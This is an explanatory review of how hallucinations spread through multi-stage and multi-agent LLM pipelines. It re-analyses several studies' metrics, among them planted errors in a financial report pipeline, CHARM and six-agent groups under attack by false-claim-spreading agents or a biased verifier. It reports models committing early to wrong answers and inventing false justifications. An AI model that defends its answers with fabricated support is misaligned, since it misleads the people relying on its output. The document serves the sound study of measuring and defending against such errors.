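# Hallucination rates and error propagation: measuring how errors spread through systems built from several model calls

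## What a hallucination rate measures, and what changes when one model call feeds another

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or is not supported by the source it should rest on. A model summarising a contract hallucinates if it gets the termination date wrong, or if it supplies a date when the contract has none. Definitions differ on borderline cases. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the word for "overconfident, plausible falsehoods", which excludes errors that a model hedges. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) also counts any claim that matches nothing in its set of reference facts, even if the claim is true.

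A hallucination rate is a proportion, so its meaning depends on whether the evaluator counts whole outputs or claims. Jamshidi and colleagues define claims as minimal, self-contained statements that someone can verify. For example, the sentence "The bakery spent £61,000 on flour and opened two shops" contains two claims.

A model's error rate per claim can differ considerably from its error rate per response. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* notes that the rate per claim is far lower, since most responses contain many claims. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 release of August 2025, gives both rates for four models. For o3, 12.7% of claims were wrong and 22.0% of responses contained at least one major wrong claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the two rates were close, at 4.5% and 4.8%. GPT-4o did slightly worse than o3 per claim (12.9%) but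 slightly better per response (20.6%), so the ranking of those two models depends on whether errors are counted by claim or by response.

A reader also can't calculate one rate from the other. An o3 response in that sample contained roughly nine claims, so if wrong claims were randomly distributed, about 70% of responses would contain at least one. OpenAI's 22% is much lower partly because OpenAI counted only major errors when scoring whole responses, and probably also because errors cluster in the same responses. Published rates also differ in other aspects of the denominator, such as whether it includes refusals to answer.

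### A false figure on its way through a pipeline

All these rates describe a model whose output goes straight to a reader. In a pipeline, the output of one model call becomes the input of another. Each call, or each agent with a fixed role, is a stage. Earlier stages are upstream and later ones are downstream.

Suppose the owner of a small bakery chain uses three stages to write the annual letter to investors. An extractor reads the invoices, an analyst compares the totals with last year's, and a writer turns the comparison into prose. The flour bill was £61,000, up from £60,000 the year before, but the extractor reports £71,000.

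The analyst may repeat the figure. It may also build on the figure and report that flour costs rose by 18%, when the true rise was under 2%. The writer may then explain that higher flour costs reduced the chain's margins. The analyst may instead correct the figure, if it has the invoices or another source to check against, such as monthly totals. Or it may drop the figure because the letter's readers don't need it.

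Correcting and dropping both keep the falsehood from the reader, though only a correction supplies the true number. The error is hardest to trace when a later call builds on the figure. If the letter mentions only the 18% rise, a search for "£71,000" finds nothing, even though the consequence of that error is in the second paragraph. Jamshidi and colleagues use a more detailed list, in which later agents may also soften or transform a claim, but the four outcomes cover most of what matters to the reader of the final output.

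Which of them occurs depends heavily on the later stage's input. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studies a pipeline for financial reports in which each agent after the first receives only the previous agent's text and no source documents. An analyst agent in that position can catch a wrong number only if it looks implausible.

### The snowballing study of 2023 and what came after

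Researchers first measured error propagation within single answers. A language model writes each part of its answer using the earlier parts as context, so an early mistake can affect later parts even without a second model.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built three sets of 500 yes/no questions. One asked whether a number was prime, and every number was. Another asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college; none had. The last listed twelve flights and asked whether they linked two cities which they did not link. ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always opened with "yes" or "no", before any working, and were wrong on 60% and 83% of questions respectively. They then defended the answer. GPT-4 declared 9677 not prime on the ground that 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685.)

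The researchers next opened a new session and asked the same model about each false claim on its own, for example "Is 9677 divisible by 13?" Averaged over the three sets, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Most of these claims are therefore better explained by the models committing to an answer and producing whatever supported it than by a gap in knowledge. However, the correct reply to these questions was always "no", so a model biased towards "no" would also have scored well.

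Asking the models to think step by step cut wrong answers to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. The prompt made first errors rare but did little to stop more errors from following one, since 95% of GPT-4's remaining mistakes still came with a claim that the model could reject when asked about it separately.

Later experiments tested more directly whether errors in the context cause further errors, by controlling how many it contained. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum over many turns and rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, even models with more than 200 billion parameters that were nearly perfect after an error-free history. Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which reason at length before answering, were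 unaffected even when every answer in the history was wrong.

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models can do worse on a problem when the prompt contains failed solutions to it, even when they are told to check those solutions before writing a new one. On thirteen competition problems from 2025, one failed draft lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 19% and GPT-5's from 87.5% to 82%. Gemini 3 Pro lost four percentage points on those problems and none on a similar set from 2024. Only the open models were also tested with an explicit warning that the draft was wrong, and the warning did not generally restore the lost accuracy.

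The two results can be reconciled by the difference in setup. Sinha and colleagues found that their thinking models' reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. The task did not require this, because the numbers to be added were still in the context. Cheng and colleagues directed the model's attention to the faulty text. A downstream stage is usually closer to the second situation, since it has to work on the upstream output.

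Whether a model corrects an error also depends on whether the error is presented as its own. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same mistake either into a model's own unfinished answer or into the user's message. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the rate of correct final answers was on average 64.5% lower when the mistake was in the model's own answer. This helps pipelines a little, because they pass each output to the next call as outside text. But when Tsui took errors that models had made unprompted and showed them to the same models in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

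A model's accuracy on clean input does not reliably predict its accuracy when the input contains earlier mistakes. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), the correlation between accuracy on individual spatial puzzles and accuracy on the same puzzles after two mistaken turns was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, comes closest to measuring what a pipeline designer needs. In long factual answers by Qwen3 models with thinking off, he compared how often a claim was false after a false claim with how often it was false after a true one. The ratio rose from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters, and Chakrabarti concludes that errors snowball faster in bigger models. But both error rates were lower in the bigger model, and the ratio rose because the rate after a true claim fell faster, from 74% to 29%. The ratios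 imply that the rate after a false claim fell from about 80% to about 50%.

### Splitting the final error in two

The same comparison works between stages. Let e be the share of upstream outputs that are wrong. Let p be the failure rate after a wrong input, that is, how often the final output is wrong when the upstream output was wrong. Let q be the failure rate after a right input. Then

final error = e·p + (1 − e)·q

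This formula comes from elementary probability and is not a metric any researcher proposed. In every run, the upstream output is either wrong or right, and the formula adds up the failures from both groups. It holds for any pipeline as long as each output is judged right or wrong as a whole, so a per-claim rate cannot be used as e.

Take two imaginary pipelines with the same q.

| | e | p | q | Wrong after a wrong input (e·p) | Wrong after a right input ((1 − e)·q) | Final outputs wrong |
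|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline A | 10% | 90% | 2% | 9.0% | 1.8% | 10.8% |
| Pipeline B | 20% | 30% | 2% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 7.6% |

Pipeline B's first stage is wrong twice as often as A's, but B delivers fewer wrong outputs because its second stage usually corrects or drops the first stage's errors. Anyone who chose between them by the first model's hallucination rate would pick the worse pipeline. With p and q unchanged, A's extractor would need an error rate of about 6.4% for A to match B.

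Adding a third stage with the same p and q as the second would widen the gap between the pipelines, raising A's final error to 11.5% and lowering B's to 4.1%. With more such stages, A would approach 16.7% and B 2.8%, whatever the first stage's error rate. This limit is q / (1 − p + q), the level at which each stage adds as many errors as it removes. Real stages differ from one another, so a real pipeline is unlikely to match these figures exactly, but later stages can still make errors more or less common without any change in the first model.

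A high p alone does not prove propagation, in which the upstream error causes the downstream one. An illegible invoice may cause the extractor to fail and then, separately, the analyst. In that case p is well above q even though the first failure did not cause the second. Chakrabarti guards against a version of this by repeating the comparison only within answers that contain both true and false claims. A cleaner method is to plant a false statement in an otherwise correct upstream output and track what happens to it downstream.

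### The case for scoring only the final answer

Someone who cares only about results can reasonably object that grading every stage is unnecessary. The investors read only the letter, so a false figure in the extractor's notes does them no harm if the analyst corrects it. Grading every stage also costs money and introduces new mistakes, since the graders are usually models themselves. OpenAI warns that the models that check its own factuality figures may make errors. In the example above, B is the right choice, and it has the better final score even though A has the better first-stage rate.

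That argument is sound for choosing between two finished systems on the kind of work they will actually do, where a stage-by-stage evaluation adds little. It fails when the system needs repair because, as Jamshidi and colleagues point out, a score for the final response cannot show at which stage an error emerged or how it changed afterwards.

A third pipeline has an extractor that is wrong only 1% of the time, with p at 90% and q at 10%. Its final error is 10.8%, the same as A's, but only 0.9 of those points follow an upstream error, compared with 9.0 in A. A flawless extractor would bring A down to 2% and the third pipeline only to 10%, assuming that p and q stayed the same after the repair, which would take an experiment to establish. The owner of the third pipeline should therefore spend the budget on improving the analyst, but the final error rate alone doesn't show this.

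## A four-stage financial report pipeline with planted errors

To measure how often later stages repeat an error, researchers can wait for errors to happen or plant them. Engineers routinely plant faults, a method called fault injection, to test whether large computer systems keep working when a part fails. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faulty messages between agents, notes that many faults are too rare or too dependent on timing to wait for, while experimenters can control and repeat planted ones.

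Planting an error in every run sets e to 100%, so the share of wrong final outputs is p. Running the same tasks without planted errors gives a baseline close to q. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, did both with seven models that answered requests by calling simulated tools, such as a weather service. In the planted runs, the first tool call had one wrong argument, so an agent that asked about London might receive the weather for Manchester. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the planted error raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. The planted argument was the only deliberate difference between the paired runs, so it probably caused most of that rise.

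Singh and Pawar applied the method to a longer chain. A researcher agent answers a question from FinanceBench, a benchmark about companies' financial filings. An analyst agent does calculations with the researcher's figures, a writer turns the results into prose, and a reviewer edits and approves the report. For each of 140 questions, a script altered two or three figures in the researcher's output before it reached the analyst. Of the 346 altered figures, 270 were dollar amounts, 49 were percentages and 27 were other large numbers. The script raised or lowered the dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and the percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

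In an invented example, a company has revenue of $80 billion and cost of sales of $50 billion. The researcher reports both correctly, but the script changes the cost to $60 billion. The analyst then calculates a gross margin of 25%, when the true margin is 37.5%. The writer, who sees only the analyst's text, explains that high costs are reducing profits. The reviewer approves this explanation because it fits the margin. Singh and Pawar call the four successive forms of the error raw fact, derived, narrative and invisible. Once the error is invisible, the report may contain no cost figure for a reader to check against the company's filing.

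### Checks at the handoffs and a check at the end

Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline with no check, with one check on the finished report, and with the same check at each of the three handoffs. The check is a simple program that makes no model calls. It compares figures in the text with reference values and allows a 2% difference. At a handoff, it marks any wrong figure and instructs the next agent to use the corrected one.

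| | Planted errors that survived | Reports free of planted errors | Rated quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 60.7% | 18.6% | 4.16 |
| One check at the end | 58.4% | 20.0% | 4.44 |
| Checks at every handoff | 16.2% | 68.6% | 3.93 |

The first two columns have different denominators. Only 16.2% of the planted errors remained after the handoff checks, but 31.4% of the reports contained at least one of them. The second column also excludes mistakes the agents made on their own, so a report "free of planted errors" may still be wrong.

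Singh and Pawar conclude that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify", but their comparison changes both when the check happens and whether the errors it finds can be corrected. An error found at a handoff can be corrected because another agent is about to work on the text. The end check came after the last agent, so it could only flag errors. A check that couldn't change the report could hardly have lowered error survival at any stage.

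The end check's small advantage over no check may even be chance. It amounts to eight errors, 202 survivors against 210. Nine errors that disappeared in the run without checks survived in the run with handoff checks, presumably because the agents wrote different text the second time. (The paper's labels for the two groups in this comparison are swapped, as its totals show.)

A fairer test would return the flagged report to the writer for one revision. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025) comes closer to this with a system that runs experiments and reports on them. Its final check blocks any claim that lacks a supporting record of a completed experiment. The rate of unsupported claims was 100% with no checks, 25% with the final check alone, and 0% with a further check before the experiments ran, so the final check accounted for most of the reduction. Confirming that an experiment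 took place is easier than confirming a reworded financial conclusion, but the result suggests that the end check in the financial pipeline did badly largely because it could not change the report.

Checking early still makes sense because the false $60 billion is easy to look up when the researcher passes it on but, like the bakery's £71,000, may be gone from the text two stages later. The experiment doesn't show how much of the fall from 58.4% to 16.2% comes from checking early and how much from being able to correct errors.

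Another part of the gain may come from access to the sources. The later agents had no filings, so each handoff check restored information that the pipeline had dropped. Singh and Pawar acknowledge that they did not test the simpler remedy of passing figures between agents in labelled data fields, with citations, so that later agents don't have to extract them from prose.

### Why the corrected reports got lower ratings

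The handoff checks caught 76.9% of the planted errors, but the pipeline replaced the false value with the correct one in only 54.0% of cases. In the other 22.9%, it removed the false figure without restoring the true one. If the analyst in the example drops the $60 billion without replacing it, the analyst cannot calculate a margin, and the writer has none to explain. The false alarm rate of 0.4% was too low to explain the lower ratings. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value directly into the next agent's input, since agents did not reliably follow an instruction to use it.

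The rating is also a poor guide to accuracy. The evaluator scored internal consistency and had no access to the true figures, so a fluent report about a false margin could outscore an accurate one with a gap. The end check raised the rating from 4.16 to 4.44 but removed almost no errors.

Gurram measured how much such a grader can miss. Three model judges compared each answer with a reference text that described the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") but did not contain the right answer. By majority vote, they found that errors rose by 2.5 percentage points, while a program that had the correct tool outputs found a rise of 22 points.

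Singh and Pawar expect the corrected reports to score higher when rated against the source filings, but they have not tested this. Some of the loss is probably real. If a reader asks about a company's margin, a report that leaves it out doesn't answer the question, even though the omission is better than a false number.

### Errors that were hidden and errors that had vanished

In a separate experiment, models looked for the planted errors in the text at each stage. GPT-4o found 72.0% of them at stage 1 and 50.9% at stage 4. Singh and Pawar take the decline as evidence that the pipeline hides errors by turning figures into calculations and then into prose. But the detection rate also falls when agents drop the incorrect figures, and these dropped errors, unlike hidden ones, don't harm the reader.

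The published numbers put rough limits on how much of the decline in GPT-4o's detection rate came from errors vanishing and how much from errors becoming harder to spot. Every detector missed the same 23.7% of the planted errors in the final output, and Singh and Pawar count these as errors that survived undetected. If all of them had vanished, GPT-4o found 50.9 of every 76.3 errors that remained, or about 67%, a drop of about 5 points from its 72.0% at the start. If none had vanished, its detection rate for errors still present fell by 21 points. Assuming that the detections were genuine, errors becoming harder to spot therefore explains between 5 and 21 points of the decline.

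Other counts show that both happened. In the experiment on checks, 39.3% of the planted errors were missing from the final reports when no checks were used, so agents probably dropped or corrected many of them. Detectors also missed 30 errors at one stage and found them at a later one. Each agent passed on only its own text, so those errors must have been present in some form all along, unless the later detections were false alarms. Finding the true proportions would require tracing the figures through the reports by hand.

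The same uncertainty affects the paper's forecast for better detectors. At stage 1, detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. Altered percentages were easier to spot than altered dollar amounts, because a large company's costs can change by 15% and still look plausible to a model without access to the filing. Singh and Pawar project that Qwen's detection would fall to between 60% and 65% by stage 4. They did not measure this, and the part of the decline that comes from hiding would be smaller for a better detector.

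### What the escape probabilities measure

Singh and Pawar summarise the spread of errors with three "escape probabilities": 24.6% at the first handoff, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. Each is one minus the detection rate of the check at that handoff. Better checks would lower all three even if the agents behaved the same, so the probabilities depend on the checks as well as on how errors spread.

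The paper treats the pipeline as a Markov process, in which the next step depends only on the error's present state, and multiplies the three probabilities to predict survival:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

The measured survival rate was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to reformatted numbers. If an agent rewrites $60 billion as 60,000 million, for example, a check that matches figures may miss it.

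Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one refers only to the errors that escaped every earlier check. But the published percentages appear to refer to all 346 errors, because they correspond to 85, 167 and 309 errors out of 346, and no whole number out of the 85 errors that escaped the first check gives 48.3%. If they do, multiplying works only if the checks miss errors independently of one another. That is unlikely here because all three checks use the same tools, so an error that gets past one has a good chance of getting past the next.

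The total number of catches supports the same conclusion. If 10.6% of errors had escaped all three checks, the checks would have caught 89.4%, but the reported figure is 76.9%, or 266 errors. The first check alone caught 261 and missed 85. If both counts use the same definition of a catch, the second and third checks caught five of those 85. Independent checks with the published rates would have caught about 48.

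Reformatting may well explain why the later checks missed the same errors, but it doesn't justify multiplying the checks' rates. Each check's measured rate already includes the reformatted numbers that it missed, so reformatting raises survival above the product only if it helps the same errors get past several checks, which would mean the checks are not independent.

An error can also escape the checks without reaching the final report. About 80 errors escaped all three checks, but only 56 reached the final reports, so at least 24 must have disappeared without any check catching them. The third escape probability probably includes many more such cases. A rate of 89.3% means that the last check failed to catch 309 errors, yet only 210 reached the final report even when there were no checks. Unless the count of survivors missed many reworded errors, the last check had no chance to catch around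 a hundred of the errors counted as escapes. This undermines the paper's claim that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery by the time an end check runs.

Gurram withdrew a stage-by-stage propagation rate that had appeared in earlier versions of the tool-use paper for a related reason. The scoring code had mostly picked out runs in which the agent's own calls were malformed, and the planted value appeared in only 1.9% of the answers from those runs. The rate depended on how the code defined a stage and was a poor measure of whether the planted error had spread.

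Singh and Pawar's advice to put the first check directly after the researcher still holds despite these problems. The counts support it more strongly than the model does, since that check made nearly all the catches. But the experiment's design also favours an early check, because every planted error was already in the text when the first check ran. A check at that point cannot catch errors the writer introduces, and late errors can do more damage than early ones.

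### What planted errors can and cannot show

Planting errors lets researchers distinguish propagation from two stages failing separately on the same input, such as an illegible invoice. If a script changes $50 billion to $60 billion and the final report contains $60 billion, the figure almost certainly came from the script.

A drawback of planting errors is that the experimenter decides how many there are. Singh and Pawar inserted two or three per report, and 60.7% of them survived. A bank can't predict from that rate alone how many of its own reports will be wrong, because that also depends on how often its researcher agent makes mistakes.

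The result also depends on where the error enters. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested three Qwen models in six arrangements of agents, including chains, debates and votes. A factual error lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 points on average when only one agent received it, and by 16 to 27 points when it was in the agents' shared input. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, information passes only from one agent to the next, so every later agent inherits the altered figure. Their survival rate should not be applied to a system in which several agents read the sources separately.

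A surviving error is also weak evidence about an agent's judgement unless the agent had a chance to notice it. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the tool results of agents that handled retail orders and flight bookings. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the error and evidence against it appeared at some point, but the evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected information in only 17 of them. Counting all 44 as cases of ignoring the evidence would misclassify the other 27. The analyst, writer and reviewer in the financial pipeline never saw the filings, so their 60.7% shows mainly that false figures pass easily through agents that cannot look them up.

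Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes models make on their own. In *Mycelium*, a review of hallucination detection, Belikova and Rykov (2026) distinguish errors that arise in ordinary use, errors that researchers provoke by arranging difficult conditions, and errors that researchers construct. They warn that constructed errors can carry traces of the method that produced them, so a detector's success on them may not transfer to natural errors.

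In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models to recognise planted mistakes in multiplication and Sudoku, then tested them on mistakes that similarly trained models had made unprompted. Recognition fell from 94% to 8% for Qwen2.5 on Sudoku and from 83% to 20% for Gemma 3 on multiplication. The multiplication drop occurred even though the error generator could reproduce 99 of 100 natural Gemma mistakes exactly. Wu and colleagues think the context of a mistake matters as well as its content. Models tend to make mistakes at particular points in a problem, whereas the generator placed its errors at random.

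The gap is not universal. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes detectors for false statements in scientific peer reviews, trained only on planted errors. One of them found all 20 genuine hallucinations in 1,161 real reviews, but its false positive rate of 22.1% would mean roughly 250 false alarms, or about a dozen for every real error.

For the financial pipeline, the difference could be in either direction. Singh and Pawar note that they did not test changes below 5%, which may be common in practice and which their checks would probably catch less often. A researcher agent might also report last year's cost instead of this year's. That number is in the filing, so a check that looks for a matching value could accept it, depending on how well it links each figure to its year.

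### CHARM and its reduction of 82.1%

*Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) reports an even larger advantage for early checks. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model looks up documents before answering. Mishra's system, CHARM, monitors a five-stage RAG pipeline. It compares each stage's output with the retrieved evidence, looks for sudden shifts in meaning, and checks whether the model's confidence rises without good reason. When the combined warning score is high enough, CHARM stops the run and tries a repair, such as a new search or a restart from the last sound stage.

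In 1,500 runs with planted errors, CHARM achieved an "error propagation reduction" of 82.1%. SelfCheckGPT, a detector that examines only the final output, achieved 18.5%. The measure is

1 − (share of final answers wrong with the system ÷ share wrong without it)

An answer counts as wrong if it does not exactly match the reference answer, so the 82.1% is a relative fall in wrong final answers on runs with planted errors. The count includes answers that would have been wrong anyway and correct answers in unexpected wording, and it does not track the planted error itself. With the same relative fall, the share of wrong answers could have dropped from 90% to 16%, or from 40% to 7%.

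The same calculation on Singh and Pawar's survival rates gives a reduction of 73% for the handoff checks and 4% for the end check. One study counts surviving figures and the other counts wrong answers, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Both comparisons also share a weakness, which is that they set early checks with repair against late checks that had little or no means of repair. CHARM could repair the errors it found, but Mishra lists no repair success rate for the detector that checked only the output.

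The 82.1% also doesn't account for false alarms, because it covers only runs with planted errors. CHARM flagged 89.4% of those runs within one stage of the error and wrongly flagged 5.3% of clean runs. At these rates, if 50 of every 1,000 runs in real use contained an upstream error, CHARM would raise about 45 correct alarms and 50 false ones.

Mishra also tried CHARM on 50 runs that had failed without a planted error. It flagged 38 (76%), compared with 92.5% of the runs with planted errors from the same benchmark. Manual inspection confirmed that an error had spread between stages in 34 of the 38. In the 12 runs that CHARM missed, the error first appeared at the final stage, so there was no later handoff where it could be stopped. The trial covered only failed runs and counted flags, not repairs, so it doesn't show how much CHARM would reduce wrong answers in ordinary use.

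## Agents revising one another's answers: a chain of three and a group of six

The agents in the financial pipeline do different jobs, but in other systems several agents answer the same question and revise one another's answers. An agent can then use its own knowledge to correct another agent's error, but it also reads that error before it writes. Two studies from 2026 measured the result by dividing the last error level by the first. The level fell by about a third in a chain of three models and rose by about a third in a group of six under attack.

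### Three models in a row

Jamshidi and colleagues ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original prompt and every earlier answer in the chain, then wrote its own version. The agents were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B.

To score an answer, a program splits it into claims and compares each claim with reference facts. A model judge also estimates the probability that each claim is correct, an unsupported inference, a fabrication, a contradiction, or inconsistent with its context. The program combines the comparison and the judge's estimates into a score from 0 to 1 for each claim, then averages the scores across the answer. Ten true claims could average 0.4 if the judge's estimates were uncertain for all of them, so the average is not the share of false claims.

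The researchers measure changes in this score in three ways. The step change is one agent's score minus the previous agent's, and the total change is the last agent's score minus the first's. The amplification factor is the last score divided by the first, so a value below 1 means the score fell. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a total change of −0.150 and an amplification factor of 0.644. In the two-agent chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345, a factor of 0.837. The average step change over all 750 handoffs was −0.072.

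### How hallucination and accuracy can fall together

Factual accuracy also fell in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. Accuracy here means agreement with the reference facts, so an answer can lose accuracy by becoming vaguer. Accuracy and the hallucination score can fall together because they aren't the shares of true and false claims, which would add up to 1. Their sum is 1.21 for the first agent and 1.04 for the last.

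Suppose the first agent writes that the bakery chain spent £61,000 on flour and that a poor harvest pushed up the price. The amount matches the invoices, but nothing supports the explanation. A cautious second agent writes that flour costs rose, possibly because of the harvest. The hedge lowers the hallucination score, but the answer no longer includes the correct amount.

Jamshidi and colleagues traced each claim by matching it with the closest claim in the next answer. Over both handoffs, the traced claims divided as follows.

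| What the next agent did | Share of traced claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected a false claim | 35.2% |
| Kept a false claim | 21.3% |
| Weakened a false claim | 19.4% |
| Dropped a claim | 11.4% |
| Made a false claim worse | 7.3% |
| Distorted or needlessly removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| Transformed a claim | 1.6% |

The researchers add the corrected and weakened claims together to get 54.6%, and conclude that the agents dealt with most hallucinations. But a weakened false claim can still mislead. An investor who reads "Flour costs may have risen by 18%" still has the wrong number. The agents corrected about a third of the claims, while about half (49.6%) stayed in the text unchanged, weakened, worsened or transformed.

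Jamshidi and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy partly to the dropped claims and the damaged true ones. The loss is only two percentage points, but other methods avoided it, and the chain had the worst accuracy in the comparison, below even a single model answering alone (0.792). A model that could look up documents had a higher hallucination score than the chain, at 0.352, but it also had the best accuracy, at 0.815, so someone who needs the exact flour bill might reasonably prefer it.

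### How much of the fall came from revision

Some of the fall in score may also come from the change of model between agents. In the published results, GPT-5.3's average over the whole experiment equals the average for first agents to six decimal places, and Llama's equals the average for third agents. The models therefore appear to have worked in a fixed order, with GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama third. If so, the factor of 0.644 compares GPT-5.3's draft with Llama's revision.

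Another test, which covered all six possible orders, helps to separate the two effects. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had final scores of 0.326 and 0.338, about 0.085 below the 0.418 that GPT-5.3 averaged when it went first. Chains that ended with Llama scored about 0.065 lower still. By this rough estimate, revising earlier answers accounts for a little over half of the total fall, and having Llama write the final version accounts for the rest.

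Removing the scoring step that splits answers into claims raised the chain's final score from 0.272 to 0.338. This difference of 0.066 is nearly as large as the average improvement from one agent to the next. The agents receive only the prompt and the earlier answers, so changing the scorer shouldn't affect what they write.

Jamshidi and colleagues also planned to test chains of five and seven agents and to plant errors in some runs, but they report results only for chains of two and three, without planted errors. The study therefore can't show how often an error in the first answer caused one in the last, or whether a fourth agent would help.

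Their mathematical model predicts how scores change in longer chains. It sets each agent's score to α times the previous score, plus a constant and some random variation. If α is between 0 and 1, each change in score is smaller than the one before, and the score levels off. The formula for the final error in a two-stage pipeline has the same form, since e·p + (1 − e)·q equals (p − q)·e + q.

The drops in score did not shrink along the three-agent chains. The published averages imply a score of 0.352 for the middle agent, so the score fell by 0.071 at the first handoff and by 0.079 at the second. Fitting the model to these averages gives an α of about 1.12 and an impossible score below zero by the sixth agent, probably because a different language model worked at each position. Three such averages are too few to support the researchers' view that the scores were converging.

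### What a last-to-first ratio leaves out

The amplification factor compares error levels at two stages without tracking individual claims between them. If the first answer has four false claims and the last answer, which is the same length, has two, the factor is 0.5. The later agents may have corrected two errors and missed two, or corrected all four and introduced two new ones. The claim tracing only partly solves this problem, because it starts with claims in the earlier answer and cannot find a falsehood that first appears in the later one.

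The factor also has two incompatible definitions when the first score is zero. The paper's equation adds 0.00000001 to the first score to avoid dividing by zero, while its algorithm uses the last score as the factor. If a first answer with a score of 0 leads to a final answer with a score of 0.3, the equation gives a factor of 30 million and the algorithm gives 0.3. A factor of 0.3 is supposed to mean that hallucination fell by 70%, but in this example the later agents introduced all of the hallucination.

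This hardly matters for the study's averages, where first scores were around 0.42, but it would matter for individual runs of a system whose first answers are usually free of errors. The total change avoids the problem, since it is +0.3 in this example.

### Six agents over five rounds

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) studied groups in which errors can travel in more than one direction. Six agents answered a question, read their neighbours' answers and answered again, for five rounds. Of the 1,317 questions, 817 came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 500 came from TriviaQA, a general knowledge test. In this study, the hallucination rate is the share of claims that are both unsupported and incorrect.

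The main results come from groups under attack. In some runs one or two agents spread false claims, and in others the attacker biased the verifier that checks claims. Without an attack, the rate stayed below 2% and did not grow between the first round and the last. The results therefore describe how a group handles errors that an attacker introduces, which may differ from how it handles errors its own agents make.

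Jamshidi's defence gives less weight to agents with high hallucination rates, checks claims with an external verifier, and excludes any agent whose rate exceeds 20%. The table compares groups with and without this defence, and includes three further results for undefended groups.

| | Hallucination rate | Last round ÷ first round | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 11.8% | 1.34 | 1.08 |
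| With defence | 7.2% | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| No defence, TruthfulQA | 13.7% | 1.41 | 1.14 |
| No defence, TriviaQA | 8.7% | 1.25 | 0.99 |
| No defence, agents in a ring | 9.1% | 1.18 | 0.86 |

The rate fell by 39%, and accuracy rose from 81.2% to 86.7%. The verifier alone brought the rate down to 8.9%, accounting for more than half of the improvement. As in the financial pipeline, much of the benefit seems to come from giving the system something to check claims against.

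It is less clear how far to trust the exact rates. The automatic verifier and two human annotators disagreed on 7.3% of a sample of 1,000 claims, which is about the same as the share of claims the defended group got wrong. The defence and the evaluation also appear to use the same verification procedure. If so, a false claim that the verifier accepts gets past the defence and isn't counted in the hallucination rate either. The rise in accuracy is some evidence that the improvement is real.

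### Propagation resistance repeats the hallucination rate

Jamshidi also reports that the defence raised "propagation resistance" from 0.882 to 0.928. This measure is one minus the average hallucination rate over all agents and rounds, so it only restates the rates in the table (1 − 0.118 = 0.882 and 1 − 0.072 = 0.928). It cannot distinguish a group in which errors spread from one in which every agent makes the same number of errors independently.

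The values in one of the paper's tables don't follow this definition. For the attack in which a single agent spreads false claims, the undefended rate is 12.8% in two tables, but resistance is 0.872 in one, which fits the formula, and 0.781 in the other.

### Checking the amplification factor against the rounds

The amplification factor in this study is the sum of the agents' hallucination rates in the last round divided by the sum in the first. Jamshidi also gives the rate for each round, so readers can recalculate the factor.

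| Attack on an undefended group | Rate in round 1 | Rate in round 5 | Recalculated factor | Reported factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents spread matching false claims | 7.1% | 11.2% | 1.58 | 1.12 |
| One agent spreads false claims | 8.2% | 14.6% | 1.78 | 1.28 |
| The verifier is biased | 8.9% | 16.4% | 1.84 | 1.45 |

For the defended group, the rates by round give a factor of 1.09, close to the reported 1.08. If the rates by round are right, undefended errors grew faster than the reported factors suggest, and the defence helped more. Jamshidi also reports a factor of 0.98 for the defended group in a test with a single round, where the factor must be exactly 1 because the first round is also the last.

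The paper's abstract also makes the defence look better by comparing results from different sets of conditions. It contrasts a factor of 1.08, the overall result with the defence, with a factor of 1.45 from the worst conditions without it. With the defence, the factor in those worst conditions was 1.12.

Even an accurate factor describes only growth within the group. A single model in the same comparison had a hallucination rate of 13.1%. The undefended group's rate was lower (a many-to-one ratio of 0.90), even though its errors grew from round to round.

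A lower factor doesn't guarantee better answers either. When Jamshidi excluded agents at a hallucination rate of 10% instead of 20%, the factor fell from 1.08 to 0.94 and the hallucination rate from 7.2% to 6.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 86.7% to 84.1%. The stricter rule excluded an average of 1.9 of the six agents, up from 1.2, so the group probably lost some correct answers along with the errors.

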